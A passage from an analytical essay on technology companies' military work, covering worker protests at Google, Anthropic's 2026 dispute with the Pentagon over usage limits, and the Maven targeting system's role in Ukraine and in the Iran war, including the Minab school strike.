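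Others who favor closer ties describe the race as already under way. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, wrote in October 2024 that the United States was in a "state of undeclared emergency," according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). He blamed the consolidation of the defense industry and argued that the Pentagon must adopt new technology because of the threat from China. Palantir sells such technology, so Sankar has an interest in that conclusion, but he could still be right about China.

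It is also uncertain how much either side would gain from an arms race. In a Foreign Policy review summarized in *Unit X (book)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Sam Winter-Levy calls the book "readable and insightful" but "at times hyperbolic," and argues that commercial technology has not yet revolutionized warfare. Kirchhoff told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that most of the technology in an advanced American destroyer is available globally, so any lead will be thin and temporary. That is a reason to keep buying new technology, but also to doubt that buying it will restore the dominance whose loss the book laments.

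### The book's treatment of its critics and of China

Bilal writes that *Unit X* presents only its authors' perspective and unfairly caricatures everyone who resisted them, including defense contractors, Pentagon factions and engineers with ethical doubts. He argues that the book avoids the debate about autonomous weapons by treating those engineers as naive. He also thinks the authors focus so much on getting technology into the Pentagon that they neglect how anyone will control it.

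Bilal's example of caricature is the book's description of two congressional staffers who tried to eliminate DIUx's budget as "small-minded." According to Responsible Statecraft, the book also reports one staffer's explanation, that their boss was angry that none of the innovation money was going to Indiana. Fred Kaplan was more impressed by this side of the book. According to the same wiki, his review in the New York Review of Books credits it with showing how bureaucracies resist change and outsiders. The authors had good reason to be impatient with officials who defended slow and expensive programs, but less reason to be impatient with engineers who objected to killing. Bilal's criticism is fair on the engineers if he has represented the book correctly.

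Bilal also accuses the book of inconsistency, because it condemns China's civil-military fusion while urging the United States to copy the strategy to exploit its own "unique advantages." Shah and Kirchhoff can answer that they object to compulsion. Shah relies on contracts to attract companies, and Kirchhoff told Cowen that it would be a mistake to nationalize the leading AI companies. He called the government's national laboratories "a place where good science goes to die." This defense holds as long as American companies can refuse, which came into question in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The academics who objected in 2018 had a broader concern, because they opposed any alliance between companies that hold the world's personal data and one country's military, even a voluntary one.

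In *Collective Property, Private Control* (2025), an essay in the London Review of Books, Laleh Khalili distrusts the companies' willingness to do military work. She thinks technology companies are courting the Pentagon for a larger share of military spending, the reverse of the familiar story in which the Pentagon courts a reluctant Silicon Valley. She is especially concerned that they sell software as a subscription, because the public pays for it but the company can update it remotely or switch it off. She says Musk briefly switched off Ukraine's access to his Starlink satellites in 2023. Shah would probably accept that companies want the money, since his case depends on incentives. The loss of control is a more serious problem for him, because a military that relies on commercial software also relies on the people who own it.

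### Refusing all military work and refusing certain uses

Shah's phrase "a vocal minority" covers people who want different things. In their letters, employees and academics both asked Google to stay out of military technology altogether. Ben Tarnoff shared that aim in the socialist magazine Jacobin, where *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon* (2018) celebrates Google's withdrawal as a victory against "US militarism." Other objectors accept some military work but refuse particular uses. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's effort to get Google's AI laboratory to keep its commitment against supporting killer robots. He left after nearly all the senior people he approached declined to act.

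Shah's argument is most effective against a complete refusal. Someone who thinks technology companies should never help a military has to explain why Microsoft was wrong to defend Ukraine's networks against Russian attacks. The 2018 employees could say that they were speaking only about Google because of its reach, but Microsoft and Amazon also have customers all over the world, so the same reasoning would rule out most of the companies whose help Shah wants. A pacifist has a more consistent answer, but it implies that nobody should have helped Ukrainians fight.

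The same argument is much weaker against people who refuse only certain uses. They can agree that China is dangerous and that the US military needs commercial technology, and still decline to build a weapon that chooses its own targets. To change their minds, Shah would have to defend that weapon specifically. Their position creates a problem when a company adopts it, because a supplier that sets conditions gains some influence over how an elected government fights. Responsible Statecraft, criticizing Silicon Valley's enthusiasts for war, warns that the people able to build a technology are not necessarily the best people to decide how to use it. That warning applies to the objectors too.

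The former official in Just Security wanted technologists to press elected leaders for a debate about the wars themselves and to help write the policies for AI, instead of trying to keep AI from the government entirely. The official wrote that no broad coalition had formed to question the president's authority to use force since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that the military would go on fighting with or without AI. This is good advice for changing a war, but it would take a long time to work. Google's employees had no special influence over Congress, but their own company published new principles about two months after their letter became public.

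Google's 2018 principles refused certain uses, but The Nation described them as backtracking because they still allowed other military work. On surveillance, they ruled out only projects that broke internationally accepted norms. Nolan told the Internet Health Report that no such norms existed beyond what the United States and its closest intelligence partners wanted to do. She said that "the weapon is the tip of the spear" and that Google was interested in the surveillance and analysis behind it. She considered the principles the last straw and left Google.

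## What has happened since: worker opposition, company limits and Maven in war

### The size of the opposition

If Shah's "vocal minority" means the people who signed the 2018 letter, he was right. Alphabet reported about 85,000 employees at the end of March 2018, so the roughly 4,000 who had signed by June were about 4.7 percent of its workforce. The final total of nearly 5,000 was just under 6 percent.

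The 6 percent of employees who signed is a minimum for the share who objected, since others may have objected without signing. The remaining 94 percent also included people who favored the contract and people who had never thought about it, but nobody counted either group.

Two surveys from 2019 measure opinion better than the signatures or Shah's impression of Maven's engineers, who were not a random sample. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, who overwhelmingly opposed their peers working on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed about 160 AI professionals in the United States. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and they were more willing when a project had humanitarian uses.

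These results support Shah on military work in general but not on weapons that choose their own targets. Maven fell between logistics and autonomous weapons, so it is hard to infer what the respondents would have thought of it. Both surveys also predate the wars in Ukraine and Iran. An anonymous survey of a random sample of technology workers would measure workers' views better than any petition if it had separate questions about logistics, drone surveillance, target selection and autonomous weapons.

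### Opposition without leverage

Shah said in 2024 that the resistance had "all passed." He was talking mainly about companies, and he has been largely right about them. Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, and in February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI.

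In June 2025, four current and former executives of Meta, OpenAI and Palantir became lieutenant colonels in a new Army unit that advises on technology. Sheera Frenkel, a New York Times reporter, discussed Silicon Valley's shift toward military work that year in KQED's *'We Have To, and Are Proud To'*. Like Shah, she thinks the war in Ukraine persuaded many executives that the military needed their help. She adds that they were jealous of Palantir's government contracts and that some had moved closer to Donald Trump.

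Frenkel found a gulf between executives and their staff. Quite a few engineers told her they worried they might be building systems to choose bombing targets, but kept quiet because they feared for their jobs after years of layoffs. Employees' silence is therefore poor evidence that they have changed their minds.

The disagreement became public again in April 2026, when more than 580 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. A third of them withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

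Their argument was narrower than the one in 2018, when employees objected to Google taking any part in the business of war. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet or to Google's own systems, so the company cannot see what users ask its models or what they do with the answers. The employees wrote that harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them." Google would have to trust the Pentagon to follow any limits the company negotiated.

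Google signed anyway, agreeing to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the agreement includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told her that this statement does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use the government wants.

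The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May. That was roughly half a percent of Alphabet's workforce, which numbered more than 180,000 at the end of 2024, and about a tenth of the share that signed in 2018. Shah could reasonably cite this as a sign that worker opposition has declined. But a DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the contract or the letter, because Google never clearly announced that it was negotiating. About 800 Google employees had also signed a letter in February supporting Anthropic's refusal to accept similar terms.

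Employees' loss of leverage is easier to establish. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google cracked down on internal communication after 2018, closing many mailing lists and the internal social network where news of Maven had first spread. Layoffs weakened employees further, and she thinks companies hope that AI will replace some engineers. Google also had more money at stake. The Next Web puts its original Maven contract at a few million dollars and the market for classified AI at tens of billions. By 2026 Google also had reason to fear what the Pentagon might do to a company that refused.

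Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to use the influence of senior colleagues instead of a large petition. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner) describes the 25-page proposal he wrote, with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered him. Turner also hoped that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would threaten to leave. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and he publicly backed Anthropic in court, but Turner believes he never made the threat. Turner left on 9 June 2026. Dean had also left by August, though nothing public connects his departure to the contract.

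Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation, because it can't rely on principled people to stand firm. His experience supports this for Google, where the contract contained no binding limits even though some of the most senior people in AI had signed the pledge.

The 2018 protest did have one lasting effect that Shah had described. According to press reports in March 2026, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Maven and they worried it might pull out again.

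Workers still oppose military work, but their opposition no longer changes what Google does. Records of how many people resign or turn down job offers over military work would show whether the opposition is shrinking better than signatures do, because leaving a job is a greater sacrifice than signing a letter. The test of workers' leverage will be whether employees at any large AI company can obtain a binding limit in a military contract.

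### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to supply the military while refusing particular uses. In July 2025 it signed one of four Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. The others went to Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting." Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 Claude was the only large language model authorized on the Pentagon's classified networks.

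The Pentagon then asked all four companies to allow "all lawful purposes," including weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, at least, the dispute was over who should set the limit, since a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans (Kumail Shah, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, 2026).

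The government argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate in wartime. Officials had also realized how much they depended on Anthropic and what losing access would mean, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). Some investors agreed with the government. Ashwin Lalendran, who used to work at the Air Force Research Lab, told Upstarts Media in *A Startup's Guide To The Anthropic Vs. Pentagon Showdown* that such decisions belong to the president, Congress and the courts, not to a company's founder or employees.

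This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's managers. It is less convincing where the law has not caught up with the technology. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that the government can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance. Anthropic's condition would rule that out, whereas a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not.

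On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually gives to companies suspected of ties to adversaries. He said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic replied that the designation could legally affect only contractors' work for the Pentagon, and it sued.

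The courts have reached conflicting results because the government used two different laws:

- In California, a federal judge suspended one designation in March and described the government's conduct as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation," according to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*. In August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had denied it due process, and it issued a permanent injunction, as Gellis and Masnick (2026) describe in *supply chain risk*.
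- In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, and one judge dissented, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

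In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, so the company remained a designated supply-chain risk under the second law despite its victory in California.

The California judge pointed out that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. That is a good argument against the punishment Hegseth announced, which extended to business unrelated to the military, but it doesn't resolve the worry about dependence, since an army can't easily drop a tool in the middle of a war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He proposed buying from several companies, which he could have done without calling Anthropic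 a security risk.

Michael said that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models, and that it had moved the work on Maven months earlier. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. He had an obvious reason to say so, and one investor had told Upstarts Media in the spring that nobody wanted to switch because Claude was the best. Still, the speed of the move suggests that Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without language models for long. That weakens both the claim that one company's refusal does great harm and the hope that it will prevent a particular use of AI.

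OpenAI signed its own contract within hours of the designation and announced limits on domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought the published terms gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance than Google's, but noted that OpenAI had released only part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine those terms.

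The dispute is also relevant to Shah's contrast between the United States, which attracts companies with incentives, and China, which orders them to help. Anthropic was free to refuse, and it kept its limits. But a company that risks losing other customers by refusing is under pressure that Shah's description of "the American way" leaves out. Even the defense founders and investors who sided with the Pentagon on the contract would not fully support the designation when Upstarts Media asked them.

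A company can hold to its limits, but none has yet shown that it can do so while keeping the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI's complete contracts would show whether it has done both. The Pentagon could strengthen its case by identifying a lawful operation that Anthropic's two exceptions prevented.

### Maven in Ukraine and Iran

The use of the Maven Smart System to help Ukraine fits Shah's argument best. By May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was using it to find possible Russian targets and pass their locations to the Ukrainians. The corps called these "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. According to Kraus, it shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Many people who object to other wars would support using American software to help a democracy resist an invasion.

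When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and about 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The software combined radar, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested which munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The system also included Claude. Katrina Manson explained in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that language models were speeding up the steps leading to a decision, not picking out targets in images.

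On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. As of June, the US government had not formally admitted causing the deaths, though it had said the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

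Reporters have pieced together several explanations from unnamed officials:

- The intelligence on the site was years out of date. Three sources told CNN that officers ignored repeated warnings to check it again for the sake of "expediency," even though the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
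- Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI contributed, as Torpey (2026) relates in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.
- The military had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

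Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts are compatible. Software can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target if its records list the building as part of a military base, and a person can approve the recommendation without noticing the error. If that is what happened, keeping a human in the loop was not enough to prevent the mistake. An officer quoted in Manson's book used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession.

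Maven's accuracy at recognizing objects may therefore have had little to do with Minab. Air Force Times reports that Maven was roughly 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent accurate in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data published in 2024. Those figures are a reason to check the software's detections, but more accurate detection would not necessarily have corrected an old record.

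People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up the same error if it merely copies existing practice. He added that militaries rarely ask for software features that would protect civilians.

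Maven's supporters think delay also does harm. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Maven played no part in that strike. His claim is the most direct argument available that the 2018 protest did harm, but to support it he would have to show that the software would have recognized the civilians and that someone would have acted on the warning. Kraus thinks the overall effect of automation on civilian deaths is unclear.

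The speed of the strikes did not produce a quick victory either. In July the American commander in the region reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. That supports the reviewer of *Unit X* who doubted that better technology could rescue a misguided war.

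The war in Iran shows that commercial software can greatly increase the number of targets a military strikes, as Shah would expect. It does not show that the strikes served a justified purpose or were more discriminating than earlier ones. Nor does it show that a boycott would have saved the children in Minab, since the Pentagon still got the system built after Google withdrew in 2018. The Minab strike is strong evidence against applying Shah's remark that "the cost of making a mistake is low" to targeting software. It also supports what Google's employees wrote about classified work, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

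The Pentagon has most of the evidence that could settle how much Maven contributed. Members of Congress have said that an officer from outside the regional command submitted a first version of the inquiry's report in April and that the command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. Investigators would need to disclose what Maven displayed about the school, who saw the warnings and how long anyone spent reviewing the target. To judge whether the software makes war more or less dangerous for civilians, outsiders would also need independently checked casualty figures for strikes made with and without it.
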